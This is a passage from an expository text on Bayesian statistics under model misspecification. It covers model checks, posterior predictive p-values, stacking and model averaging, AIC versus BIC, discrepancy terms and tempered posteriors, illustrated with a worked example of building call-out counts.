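Bailey and Box applied the idea to a 32-run experiment on the strength of a metal coating, in which two runs looked suspicious. They found that the data were 1.9 times as probable if one unspecified run had five times the usual standard deviation as if all the runs were sound. They took this as some indication that the model should allow for outliers. This ratio is the kind of comparison between models that Lindley recommended, and most Bayesians would call it weak evidence.

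An analyst who uses such a check has an alternative in mind but does not have to give it a prior probability or work out its predictions in full. Many simpler checks require even less. For example, someone who plots the differences between the data and a fitted line can notice a curve without having thought of a particular one beforehand.

### Being coherent and wrong

Several statisticians discussed models in their published comments on Lindley's 2000 paper. John Nelder said that the set of scientific theories is open-ended because someone may always propose a new one. Probabilities need a fixed set of possibilities, so a person can be "coherent and wrong". Nelder did not think a leftover category for "theories I have not thought of" was adequate.

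Lindley replied that people who express their beliefs coherently are never wrong on the evidence they have, and he challenged his critics to define "wrong". More evidence may show that such people were mistaken, but that is true of everyone. This is a fair defense of the person, but Nelder's point is about the model. An analyst who considers only Poisson distributions can be coherent and still be wrong in the ordinary sense, by expecting about two buildings in every hundred to report no call-outs when eleven do.

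George Barnard traced the problem to the rule that the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation add up to one. The negation does not assign the data a probability, as a statistical hypothesis must. Barnard concluded that likelihoods are the right way to compare hypotheses within a model, and that the main use of p-values is to warn that the whole model may be wrong. Lindley repeated his answer that an analyst who thinks of a new hypothesis adds it to the set, but this does not explain what should prompt the analyst to look for one.

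David Cox took a position between Box and Lindley. He considered something like a significance test unavoidable, because data can show important features that nobody anticipated, and because one should not merge sources of information that contradict each other. He agreed that a test requires some idea of an alternative, but not that the alternative needs a probability distribution. For example, people can test whether a relationship is a straight line without specifying what shape it would have if it were not. Lindley conceded that such tests are possible but added that their quality depends on the alternative. He is right, but Cox's position still holds, because an analyst can know roughly which faults a test is good at finding without being able to model them.

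Lindley suggested three explanations for data that contradict a prior. The person may have overlooked a possibility, something astonishing may have happened, or the prior may have been too confident. He recommended long-tailed distributions to guard against overconfidence. But the person has to notice the contradiction before they can tell these explanations apart, and Box designed his checks to reveal it.

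John Kingman worried more about the distribution of the data than about the prior, because statisticians so often choose that distribution for convenience. He mentioned claims that a disaster at a nuclear power station has some minute probability, which engineers obtain by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. If three safety devices each fail once in a thousand times, and engineers treat their failures as independent, they will calculate that all three fail together once in a billion times. But if a flood with a probability of one in 100,000 would disable all three, the true risk is about 10,000 times as high. Nobody can check the assumption of independence by waiting for disasters, so neither Box's approach nor Lindley's helps much unless someone thinks of the flood.

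### Posterior predictive checks

Box's check needs a prior that the analyst takes seriously as a forecast. Many analysts use very vague priors, which spread probability so widely that almost no data would be surprising. A flat prior on every positive Poisson rate does not even yield a predictive distribution, because its probabilities do not add up to one.

A posterior predictive check avoids this by forecasting from the fitted model. As Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* explains in the guide to that widely used program for Bayesian analysis, the analyst simulates new data sets from the fitted model and compares some feature of them with the same feature of the real data. In the counts example, take again the 100 buildings that average exactly 4 call-outs, 11 of which report none. The analyst starts with a flat prior and repeats three steps:

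1. Draw a rate λ from the posterior, which is centered near 4 with a standard deviation of 0.2.
2. Simulate 100 counts from the Poisson distribution with that rate.
3. Record how many of them are zero.

The simulated data sets contain about 1.9 zeros on average, and about one in 90,000 contains 11 or more. This proportion is called a posterior predictive p-value.

Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that applied Bayesians need such calculations as well as Bayes' rule. His student Andrew Gelman later had the idea of averaging over the posterior to find out whether a chi-squared statistic was too large for a model he had fitted. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, recalls that Rubin recognized the idea as an example of his own method. Several journals rejected the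 resulting paper before it appeared as *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996).

That paper extended the method to features that depend on the parameters as well as the data, which it calls discrepancies. An example for the Poisson model is

D(y, λ) = Σ (k_i − λ)² / λ

For each λ drawn from the posterior, the analyst calculates D for the real counts and for a simulated set. D is about 300 for the real counts and about 100, with a standard deviation of 15, for the simulated ones.

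Gelman and Shalizi, who treat the prior as a testable part of the model, made such checks central to their philosophy in 2013. They describe Bayesian statistics as a way to derive a model's consequences, which the analyst then compares with the data. If the model fails, the analyst revises it, a step Bayes' rule doesn't cover. Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder replied the same year in *The Humble Bayesian*. They agreed that Bayesians should check their models, but argued that Bayesians can do this and still treat probabilities as measures of support for hypotheses. Their humble Bayesian regards every posterior as conditional on a model, and uses checks to judge whether conclusions within the model apply to the real world.

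All of these authors would distrust the Poisson model after seeing 11 zeros, but for different reasons. Box, and Gelman and Shalizi, would distrust it because it almost never produces so many. A humble Bayesian could keep the posterior for λ as a statement about what follows from the model, but would not use it to predict how many buildings the firm can skip. Lindley would ask what explains the zeros better. The geometric distribution with mean 4 is about 3,200 times as likely as the Poisson to give exactly 11 zeros, so he would prefer the geometric if those were the only candidates. Yet the geometric failed Davies's test of adequacy, because it normally produces more than 11 zeros. Someone who only compares the candidates would choose the geometric and stop there, whereas someone who follows Box would go on to check it and find it doubtful too.

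Lindley's demand for an alternative is easy to satisfy here. With repeated observations, an analyst can always consider a model that gives each possible count its own unknown probability. That model can match the observed 11 percent exactly, so there is always a better alternative to a Poisson distribution that fits badly. The disagreement matters more when the data arise only once, as with the carbon flows from the Harvard Forest, because there may be no obvious larger model.

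### Using the data twice

Posterior predictive checks use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting brings the model closer to the data, so the check may miss a fault. In Box's example with eight successes in ten trials, the prior predictive check gave 0.0013. If the experimenter first updates the prior on those ten trials, the probability of eight or more successes in another ten is 0.026, twenty times as high.

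In the extreme case, the check is useless. If an analyst fits a Poisson model with a nearly flat prior and then checks the average count, the simulated averages are centered on the observed one, so the p-value is always close to one half, whether the model is right or wrong.

A p-value from an ordinary exact test falls below 0.05 in 5 percent of data sets when the model is right (ignoring the discreteness of count data). Critics object that posterior predictive p-values lack this property. When the epidemiologist Sander Greenland raised the issue, Gelman denied that there was a calibration problem. He interprets the p-value directly, as the probability that new data from the fitted model would be more extreme than the observed data. In his view, the dispute depends on whether someone wants to reject true models at a fixed rate or to explore how a model fails. He prefers graphs to p-values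 in any case.

This answers the objection for people who want to explore, but they still need to know that an unremarkable p-value may mean very little. One remedy is to check features that the fitting does not directly match. Fitting a Poisson model sets its one parameter to match the mean, so checking the number of zeros still tests the model. In large samples, a two-sided check of the zeros at the 5 percent level would reject a correct Poisson model about 3.5 percent of the time, which is only slightly too cautious.

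For the Poisson model, an analyst can avoid the problem altogether. Given that 100 buildings had 400 call-outs in total, the model implies that each call-out was equally likely to come from any building, whatever the value of λ. The expected number of buildings with none is then

100 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8

and the probability of 11 or more is about one in three million. The posterior predictive check gave one in 90,000, so it understated the conflict but led to the same conclusion. Few complicated models allow such an exact calculation. A more general solution is to fit the model to some of the data and check it on the rest, although both steps then have fewer observations to work with.

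A very small posterior predictive p-value is still strong evidence of misfit, but a p-value near one half may only mean that the analyst checked something the model was bound to fit.

### Testing a model already known to be false

If every model is false, rejecting one seems to tell people nothing new. In the discussion of Lindley's paper, the forensic scientist Ian Evett asked, "Why do we play these silly games?" He was complaining about tests of Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, a rule for calculating how common each pair of gene variants is. If a variant makes up a fraction p of all copies of a gene, the rule implies that a fraction p² of people inherit it from both parents. This requires conditions, such as completely random mating, that no real population meets, yet forensic laboratories tested the rule whenever they started to use a new part of the DNA.

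A court needs to know how wrong the rule is. Suppose p is 0.1, so the rule predicts that 1 person in 100 has two copies. A small amount of inbreeding might raise this to 1 in 92. A large enough study would reject the rule, but the error would hardly affect the strength of the evidence. A small study might fail to reject it even if the error were serious.

The course notes *Model Checking* tell students to ask whether a model is good enough for its purpose, not whether it is true, though they note that "good enough" is hard to specify. As with Box's maxim, that depends on the purpose. A million records would be enough to detect the Poisson distribution's tiny error about buildings with exactly two call-outs, but no plan is likely to depend on it. Of 100 buildings, 11 had no call-outs, so the real proportion is probably between 6 and 19 percent. The model's 1.8 percent is therefore much too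 low for a firm deciding how many buildings to skip.

Analysts can ask the same question before they have data. Stan's guide recommends simulating from the prior to find priors that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong place. For instance, an exponential prior with mean 1,000 for the Poisson rate implies that half of all buildings have more than about 690 call-outs a week. Anyone who knows the business can reject that prior without an alternative model or a significance level.

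The same reasoning applies to methods. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (2019) advises statisticians to use Bayesian models to construct procedures, and then test how they perform in realistic situations that break the models' assumptions. In the counts example, the analyst already knew that the Poisson model was false, but this test would reveal that its falsity makes the intervals for the mean too narrow.

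A failed check also doesn't determine how to repair the model. The 11 zeros could arise because rates vary between buildings, as they do in the example, or because a tenth of the buildings are vacant and the rest share a rate of about 4.45. Both explanations give the right mean and the right number of zeros, but with varying rates about seven or eight buildings in a hundred would have ten or more call-outs, and with vacant buildings only one or two would. An analyst who has thought of both explanations can choose between them by checking the busiest buildings.

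## Comparing and combining models when none is true

A failed check gives the maintenance firm reason to distrust its Poisson model, but the firm still has to predict next week's call-outs. Suppose its analyst has only the Poisson and geometric models, both with the mean fixed at 4 for simplicity. The analyst can pick one or combine them, and the best way to combine them depends on what the analyst believes about this list of models.

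### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three cases in their 1994 book *Bayesian Theory*. *Model selection as point estimation* (Gutiérrez-Peña, 2022) restates their definitions. In the M-closed case, the analyst believes that one of the listed models is true, without knowing which. In the M-complete case, the analyst has a belief model that is not on the list and uses it to evaluate the listed models. In the M-open case, the truth is not on the list either, and the analyst has no belief model, perhaps for lack of time or competence.

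Real M-closed problems are rare. *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) gives the example of a computer simulation in which one of the candidate models generated the data. The firm would face an M-complete problem if its analyst believed that rates vary between buildings according to a gamma distribution, but its scheduling software accepted only Poisson or geometric forecasts. *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size* (Clarke, Clarke and Yu, 2013) suggests the collected works of Shakespeare, read as a sequence of letters, as an M-open example. One can predict the next letter better than chance, but it makes no sense to model how Shakespeare produced it.

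This example uses a stricter definition of M-open than Bernardo and Smith's. Clarke and colleagues call a problem M-open only if nobody can imagine a true model, whereas Bernardo and Smith also include problems where the analyst has not formulated one. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that researchers still do not agree on how to define M-complete and M-open. The rest of this section follows Bernardo and Smith's definition, under which the same 100 counts can fall into any of the three cases, depending on who analyzes them.

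Key, Pericchi and Smith treated the choice of a model as a decision problem in 1999, and Vehtari and Ojanen follow their approach. The analyst chooses the model with the highest expected utility,

Σ u(M_k, z) p(z | beliefs)

where u(M_k, z) is the reward for having predicted with model M_k when z occurs, for example the log score. The three cases differ in where the beliefs about z come from. In the M-closed case, they are an average over the listed models, weighted by the probability that each is true. In the M-complete case, they come from the belief model. The analyst with the scheduling software can therefore calculate both models' expected log scores directly from the negative binomial distribution.

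In the M-open case, the analyst has no such distribution and uses the data as a substitute. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) credits Key, Pericchi and Smith with examining cross-validation from this perspective, and the textbook chapter *Cross-validation and Bayes factors* traces the justification to Bernardo and Smith. However, *Some Bayesian predictive approaches to model selection* shows that such arguments, including Bernardo and Smith's own, can mislead when they simply replace the true distribution with the observed data.

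According to *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023), analysts who treat an M-complete problem as M-closed often make a biased prediction based on a wrong model.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging gives each model its posterior probability as a weight:

w_k = p(y | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(y | M_j) p(M_j)

The prediction for a new observation is then Σ w_k p(z | y, M_k). Suppose the analyst gives the Poisson and geometric distributions equal prior probabilities and sees one building with six call-outs. The Poisson's weight rises to 0.67, and the predicted probability that the next building has no call-outs is 0.67 × 0.018 + 0.33 × 0.200 = 0.079.

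If one of the two distributions governs every building, 0.079 is the right probability for someone with this evidence. The analyst doesn't know which distribution holds and so hedges between them. More data reduce the need to hedge. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) states the standard result that, in the M-closed case, the posterior probability of the true model approaches one as the sample grows.

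When every model is false, the one nearest the truth normally gets all the weight in the long run. The average then becomes the geometric distribution alone, which has a divergence of 0.052 from the truth.

### How the losing model improves the prediction

Suppose the analyst instead predicts with a fixed mixture that gives weight w to the Poisson and 1 − w to the geometric:

q_w(k) = w e⁻⁴ 4^k / k! + (1 − w) 0.2 × 0.8^k

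The mixture's divergence from the truth is smallest at w = 0.34, where it is 0.012, less than a quarter of the geometric's. The table shows why the mixture does better.

| | Truth | Poisson | Geometric | Mixture, w = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call-outs | 0.111 | 0.018 | 0.200 | 0.138 |
| Exactly five | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Ten or more | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.074 |
| Variance | 12 | 4 | 20 | 14.6 |
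| Divergence from the truth | 0 | 0.40 | 0.052 | 0.012 |

The geometric model gives too much probability to zero and to very large counts, and too little to counts in the middle. The Poisson model has the opposite faults, so the errors partly cancel when the two are combined. A model can therefore be much worse than another and still improve the combined prediction if its errors differ.

Model averaging cannot produce this mixture because its weights are the probabilities that all the buildings follow the Poisson or that all follow the geometric, and a hundred buildings are enough to put nearly all the weight on one of the two. The mixture is also false, but it is closer to the truth because it treats each building separately, as if 34 percent of counts came from the Poisson and the rest from the geometric.

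### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that would have predicted best. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for combining point predictions, and Leo Breiman developed it in 1996. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole distributions. They choose the weights that maximize

(1/n) Σ_i log [ Σ_k w_k p(y_i | all observations except y_i, M_k) ]

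where the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. As in leave-one-out cross-validation, the models that score each observation are fitted without it.

Stacking takes the logarithm of the combined prediction, so a model gains weight by predicting well where the others predict badly. The method Yao and colleagues call pseudo-BMA takes the logarithm of each model's predictions separately, sums these into a total cross-validation score, and weights the model in proportion to exp(score). In the counts example, where nothing is fitted, these weights equal the model averaging weights and concentrate on the geometric just as fast. Replacing the marginal likelihood with cross-validation is therefore not enough to keep the Poisson in the prediction.

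The older form of stacking, which minimizes the squared error of the combined mean, would not help either. Both models predict a mean of 4, so every weight gives the same squared error.

With 100 buildings, the stacking weight on the Poisson has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could easily be 0.2 or 0.5. Having to estimate the weight lowers the expected log score by about 1/(2n) per building, or 0.005 here, which is small next to the gain of 0.040 from using the mixture. With only a dozen buildings, the loss would be about as large as the gain.

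### The experiments of Yao and colleagues

Yao and colleagues first drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and used eight candidate models with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, model averaging converged to the candidate with mean 3, whose divergence from the truth is 0.08. Stacking kept a combination of candidates, which can be closer to the truth. For example, a mixture with weight 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4 has a divergence of about 0.01. Stacking had the better log score except in extremely small samples.

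They then added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4, keeping the sample at 15 observations. Each copy received its own prior probability, so model averaging moved toward mean 4 and predicted worse. In a typical sample, the evidence favors mean 3 over mean 4 by about 4.5 to 1, so five copies of mean 4 together outweigh mean 3. Stacking did not change, because the copies add no new mixtures. George and others have proposed priors that correct for such redundancy, but the analyst first has to recognize which models are nearly the same.

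In another experiment, the outcome depended weakly on 15 variables, and each candidate regression contained just one of them. Of the seven methods Yao and colleagues compared on samples of 5 to 200 observations, stacking of distributions did best overall. Model averaging beat choosing a single model, but the advantage disappeared as its weight concentrated on one regression. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes Edward George's claim that model averaging is well suited to improve on single models when the whole class is misspecified. The experiment supports this claim when the sample is small enough that several models keep appreciable weight.

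The result was less expected in the M-closed version of the experiment, where the candidate models used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the largest was true. In large samples, most methods gave the true model nearly all the weight, but model averaging did not, and its predictions were worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients. Model averaging is optimal on average over the situations that the prior describes, but this guarantees little for one particular set of coefficients. The result doesn't refute the standard theory, which implies that the true model should eventually get nearly all the weight as the sample grows, but it shows that model averaging can predict worse than other methods with as many as 200 observations.

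Yao and colleagues' data on 3,020 households in Bangladesh show why stacking weights are not probabilities of being true. Eight models predicted which households with arsenic-contaminated wells would switch to a safe well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model with curves for distance and arsenic level, but it gave 0.09 to a simple logistic regression, which is a special case of that model. At very short distances, the flexible model predicted that households would be less likely to switch as distance increased. Yao and colleagues treat this as a flaw, because such curves tend to fluctuate at the edge of the data. Including the simple model made the decline slightly less steep. A model with zero weight isn't necessarily poor either, because another model may already supply whatever it could contribute.

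### What later work has changed

Stacking originally gave each model one weight for all predictions. Yao and others later developed hierarchical stacking, in which the weights depend on the inputs. If the firm's new buildings all had similar rates and its old ones varied widely, the Poisson could get more weight for new buildings. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) combines three models of stars in this way, with weights that vary smoothly with a star's measured properties. It reports that hierarchical stacking had already outscored fixed weights in several of Yao and others' examples.

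Researchers also stack with other scores. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) uses the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and what happened. Unlike the log score, it penalizes distant misses more than near ones. The two forecasts described earlier both gave a probability of 0.1 to six call-outs, the number that occurred. The one that gave 0.9 to five has a penalty of 0.8, while the one that gave 0.9 to sixty has a penalty of 44. The choice of score makes little difference in the counts example, where the best weight on the Poisson under this score is 0.35.

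*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) modifies a method in which a language model, rather than a person, writes the candidate models. There is no reason to expect the true model to be among them, and weights based on likelihood can concentrate on a single wrong one, so the paper replaces those weights with stacking. *ELISA* (2026), a toolkit for analyzing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra, supplies what users need for either kind of weighting and lets them choose, but suggests stacking when the main goal is predictive accuracy.

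Stacking may not always be best. Clarke and colleagues compared it with four other methods on M-complete problems, using lists of 29 nested regressions. One of their own methods performed best overall. It takes the median of the models' predictions, weighted by approximate posterior probabilities. As the problems became more complex, the methods sometimes fell back on the simplest model, and no method was generally better than the rest. Clarke and colleagues judged point predictions, whereas Yao and colleagues scored whole distributions, so their results do not contradict each other.

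### Why AIC and BIC disagree

For each parameter, AIC subtracts 1 from the maximized log likelihood, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size n. BIC roughly approximates the log marginal likelihood, so analysts such as Clarke and colleagues use it to approximate the weights in Bayesian model averaging.

AIC and BIC serve different purposes, though people often present them as rival answers to one question. AIC estimates which fitted model will predict new data best, while BIC compares how well the evidence supports each model, assuming that one of them is true. The forum post *cross validation vs bayesian model comparison* uses the example of a simulated die that is either fair or has unknown probabilities for each face. Suppose the die has 100 faces, half with probability 1.14 percent and half with 0.86 percent. The fair model is then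 false, with a divergence of 0.01 per roll. The other model contains the truth but has 99 free parameters, and estimating them from n rolls gives it an expected divergence of about 99/(2n) per roll. The false model therefore predicts better until there are about 4,950 rolls.

AIC switches to the larger model at this point, on average, whereas BIC switches at about 48,000 rolls. An exact Bayesian comparison with a uniform prior would switch at about 23,000. BIC keeps the fair model much too long if the goal is to predict the next roll.

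BIC does better when the smaller model is true. Suppose the firm's counts were geometric, and the analyst compared the geometric family with the negative binomial family, which has one more parameter. In large samples, AIC would include the unnecessary parameter about 16 percent of the time, and adding more buildings would not lower that rate. BIC would include it in about 3 percent of samples of 100 buildings and 0.2 percent of samples of 10,000. A scientist who wants to know whether the parameter is needed would prefer BIC, while a firm that only wants forecasts loses little by using AIC.

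The Poisson and geometric models have the same number of parameters, so their penalties cancel. AIC and BIC therefore give the same ranking, with the geometric first, and weights based on either criterion soon fall to nearly zero for the Poisson. If no listed model is true and the aim is to predict, allowing a mixture matters more here than choosing between AIC and BIC.

### Whether the M-open case is coherent

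A Bayesian can object that nobody should be in the M-open case. A coherent person has some probability for every possible count next week, and those probabilities amount to a belief model. An analyst who thinks a mixture might predict better should follow Lindley's advice and put the mixture into a larger model, with w as an unknown parameter.

To do this, Gutiérrez-Peña gives w a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule, and uses its posterior mean as the weight. With a uniform prior and 100 buildings, the posterior for w has a standard deviation of about 0.12 and is centered near 0.34, almost exactly the stacking result. The average log odds in favor of this larger model over the geometric correspond to odds of about 27 to 1. The analyst thus gets the better prediction by Bayes' rule, without cross-validation. Betancourt also saw promise in fitting models as components of one comprehensive model,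 which he thought gave the small world an intriguing new interpretation.

So the objection is right that an analyst need not stop at the original list. But the mixture is still 0.012 away from the truth, so the larger model is misspecified too. The posterior for w describes which mixture is nearest to the truth, and an analyst who knows this faces the same problem of interpretation as before. Adding a third component gives another misspecified model, unless it happens to contain the truth. Yao and colleagues write that the model space "can be always extended", and each extension enlarges the small world, but the analyst still has to stop somewhere.

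Combining separate models can also work better in practice than building a larger model that includes them, though Yao and colleagues would ideally build the larger one. When they combined three regressions on samples of 4 to 50 observations, stacking predicted better than fitting a full mixture, which took about 30 times as long. The samples were too small to estimate the mixture's weights and regressions together.

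Another defense of the M-open case gives the models no probabilities, which avoids the contradiction of assigning a positive probability to a model known to be false. Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, treat models as part of the available actions instead of as unknown states of the world. The analyst chooses weights much as the firm chooses how many crews to hire, without having to believe that the choice is true.

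The analyst still needs beliefs about future data to compare the actions. Gutiérrez-Peña derives the reuse of data by putting a prior over all possible distributions and letting the prior's weight go to zero. The analyst's beliefs about the next building are then the proportions observed so far, and maximizing expected log score under them gives the stacking weights for the two fixed models. But these beliefs also treat any count missing from the records, such as 17 call-outs, as impossible, which nobody believes and which violates Cromwell's rule. The observed proportions are good enough for choosing one weight with data from 100 buildings, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether to prepare for a week worse than any on record.

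## Enlarging the model or changing Bayes' rule

A mixture of the Poisson and geometric distributions predicted the firm's call-outs better than either one alone, because their errors partly canceled. Errors can also cancel inside an ordinary Bayesian analysis, which can lead the posterior to favor bad models over a good one. Statisticians have proposed fixing this either by enlarging the model until it describes the data better or by keeping the model and changing the rule for updating it.

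### How bad models can predict well together

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a regression problem with 50 explanatory variables, of which only the first four affected the outcome. The candidate models used no variables, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, but the simulated data mixed two kinds of observation, chosen each time by a fair coin flip. In one kind, the variables were random and the noise had variance 1/20. In the other, every variable and the outcome were exactly zero.

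The model with four variables contains the correct regression function, and its best noise variance is 1/40, the average over the two kinds of observation. The posterior nevertheless favored models with far too many variables. Its predictions had large squared errors, and it overstated their accuracy. When the noise had constant variance, the same analysis worked very well.

The points at zero cause the trouble even though they lie exactly on the true regression function. In a polynomial version of the experiment, the true function was zero everywhere, and Bayesian regression on 100 points produced a curve with spurious bends. Fitting only the points away from zero, about half the data, gave good predictions.

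A simplified calculation shows how this can happen, using a group of regression functions that all assume a noise variance of 1/80. They correctly predict zero when the variables are zero, but elsewhere their predictions scatter around the true function with variance 3/80. Each one's expected log score is 0.90 per observation lower than that of the best member of the model. But their average has variance 1/80 at zero and 1/80 + 3/80 = 1/20 elsewhere. This resembles the real pattern of noise, which no single member can reproduce, and the average scores 0.25 higher than the best member.

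Bayes' rule rewards a large model for such averages. The marginal likelihood of the model with 40 variables measures how well its averaged forecasts perform, so the model can gain posterior probability even when all the regression functions to which it gives most weight are poor. In one run, after about 90 observations, the Bayesian forecasts led the best member by more than 30 in total log score. If the model and prior were right, a lead this large would have a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so a check of the kind Box recommended would have exposed the problem.

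Grünwald and van Ommen use "bad misspecification" for cases where some mixture of a model's members is closer to the truth than any single member. Bad misspecification is necessary for the failure but not sufficient. The Poisson model of the call-outs is badly misspecified, but its posterior quickly concentrates on the nearest member because the model has only one parameter.

In the simulation, the posterior eventually concentrates on the good model, but this takes very large samples with 50 variables and much larger ones with 100. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited variables it would never recover, though they do not prove this. Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that such a permanent failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

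The design is extreme, and the effect is weaker if the points at zero vary a little. But Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting with temperature data from Seattle's airport and air pollution data from London. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems with the simulated data, so switching to another standard method is not an easy fix.

### Adding what the model leaves out

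The most direct repair is to let the noise variance depend on the explanatory variables. The model would then contain the truth, and the bad regression functions would lose their advantage. Using the negative binomial family for the call-outs is the same kind of repair.

An analyst who does not want to guess how the rates vary can use a nonparametric model, such as one that allows any distribution of rates across buildings. This model also contains the true process. It still excludes some possibilities, because every mixture of Poisson distributions has a variance at least as large as its mean. If the firm made four scheduled visits to nearly every building, the variance of the counts would be far below their mean.

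In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) accepts that a better model would remove many of the problems that new updating rules address. He adds that a flexible model can be hard to compute and interpret, and that even a very complex one may be misspecified. For instance, Philippe Gagnon and Yoshiko Hayashi found regressions in which even the tails of Student's t distribution were not heavy enough to remove the influence of outliers.

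### A term for the model's error

Scientists often want to keep a model because its parameters have a physical meaning. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding the model's error as a further unknown:

measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here η(x, θ) is the output of the scientific model at input x, and δ(x) is the discrepancy between that output and reality. They gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over curves. It makes the values at any set of inputs jointly normal, usually with similar values at nearby inputs.

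Anthony O'Hagan and Jenny Brynjarsdottir studied a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before losses such as friction. Its true value is 0.65, but the real machine produces

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

which falls further below the line as the effort increases. O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, reports what happens to the estimate of β if the analyst ignores the discrepancy. The table gives posterior means, with standard deviations in brackets.

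| Range of effort | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the true efficiency is 17 standard deviations from the estimate, and more measurements only make the analyst more confident in the wrong value.

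Adding a discrepancy with a generic prior makes the posterior for β much wider and stops it from getting worse as data accumulate. The posterior still misses the true value of 0.65 because the data determine only the sum βx + δ(x). If β is 0.65, the discrepancy is −0.12 at x = 2 and −0.43 at x = 4. If β is 0.5, the discrepancy is 0.18 at x = 2 and 0.17 at x = 4. Both pairs of β and δ describe the real machine perfectly, so even unlimited data could not distinguish them. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior, and a prior centered on zero gives more weight to small discrepancies, which pulls β toward the slope of the best-fitting line.

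O'Hagan then used what an engineer would know about the machine. There is no loss at zero effort, the curve starts with slope β, and the losses grow with effort, so δ and its slope are zero at x = 0, and its slope is negative at 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions rule out β = 0.5, for which δ would have to start with a slope of 0.15. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) concludes that only realistic priors on the discrepancy recover the true parameter. Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a teaching example on estimating gravitational acceleration from a falling ball, reaches the same conclusion.

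The generic term is still useful for prediction within the range of the data, where the analyst needs only the sum. With measurements up to x = 4, more data improve predictions at x = 1.5 but not at x = 6. At x = 6 the machine produces 3.0 units of work. The true efficiency of 0.65 predicts 3.9, and the wrong estimate of 0.565 is closer, at 3.4. To extrapolate, the analyst also has to know how the losses grow beyond x = 4.

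Redefining β can make it identifiable without such knowledge. According to *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021), Matthew Plumlee constrained the discrepancy so that β gives the smallest squared error over a chosen range of inputs. For the machine, this requires the average of xδ(x) over the range to be zero. With efforts from 0.1 to 4, β is 0.565. This value is right for someone who wants the best straight line, but not for an engineer who wants the efficiency before losses.

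### Raising the likelihood to a power

The other kind of repair leaves the model alone and reduces the influence of the data. A power posterior, also called a tempered posterior, is

w_η(θ | y) ∝ w(θ) q_θ(y)^η

where ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to one. If η = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and if η = 0, the data have no effect. With η = 1/2, 100 independent observations count as much as 50 normally would.

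Grünwald's method for choosing the power, SafeBayes, predicts each observation from the ones before it and selects the η with the smallest total loss. The usual Bayesian score would be

Σ −log [average of q_θ(y_i)]

where the average is over the power posterior based on the earlier observations. SafeBayes instead uses

Σ average of [−log q_θ(y_i)]

This scores the members separately and then averages their losses, so a group of bad members gets no credit for errors that cancel.

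In the 50-variable simulation, Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the noise assumption was right and far better when it was wrong. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy with the wrong assumption as with the right one, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. In the polynomial example, it chose a power of about 0.4. They also tried the usual Bayesian approach of learning η as another parameter, but this failed because the mixtures that cause the problem do well on the ordinary score.

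A power can also correct the width of a posterior. In the counts example, the posterior variance of the Poisson rate is 0.04 with 100 buildings, while the estimate's actual variance is 0.12. Setting η = 1/3 triples the posterior variance, so 95 percent intervals contain the true mean about 95 percent of the time instead of 74 percent. If a model has several parameters, each may need a different correction, and Jewson notes that a single power cannot generally provide them all.

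However, the power hardly affects the firm's predictions. With a flat prior and 100 buildings, the predicted probability of no call-outs is 0.0185 under Bayes' rule and 0.0189 with η = 1/3, while the true probability is 0.111. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that this is typical. For any range of powers bounded away from zero and infinity, the predictive distributions all approach that of the model's single best-fitting member as the sample grows. In one of their simulations, powers from 0.01 to 100 gave almost equally good predictions even in moderate samples. They conclude that changing the power cannot correct prediction errors caused by a wrong model.

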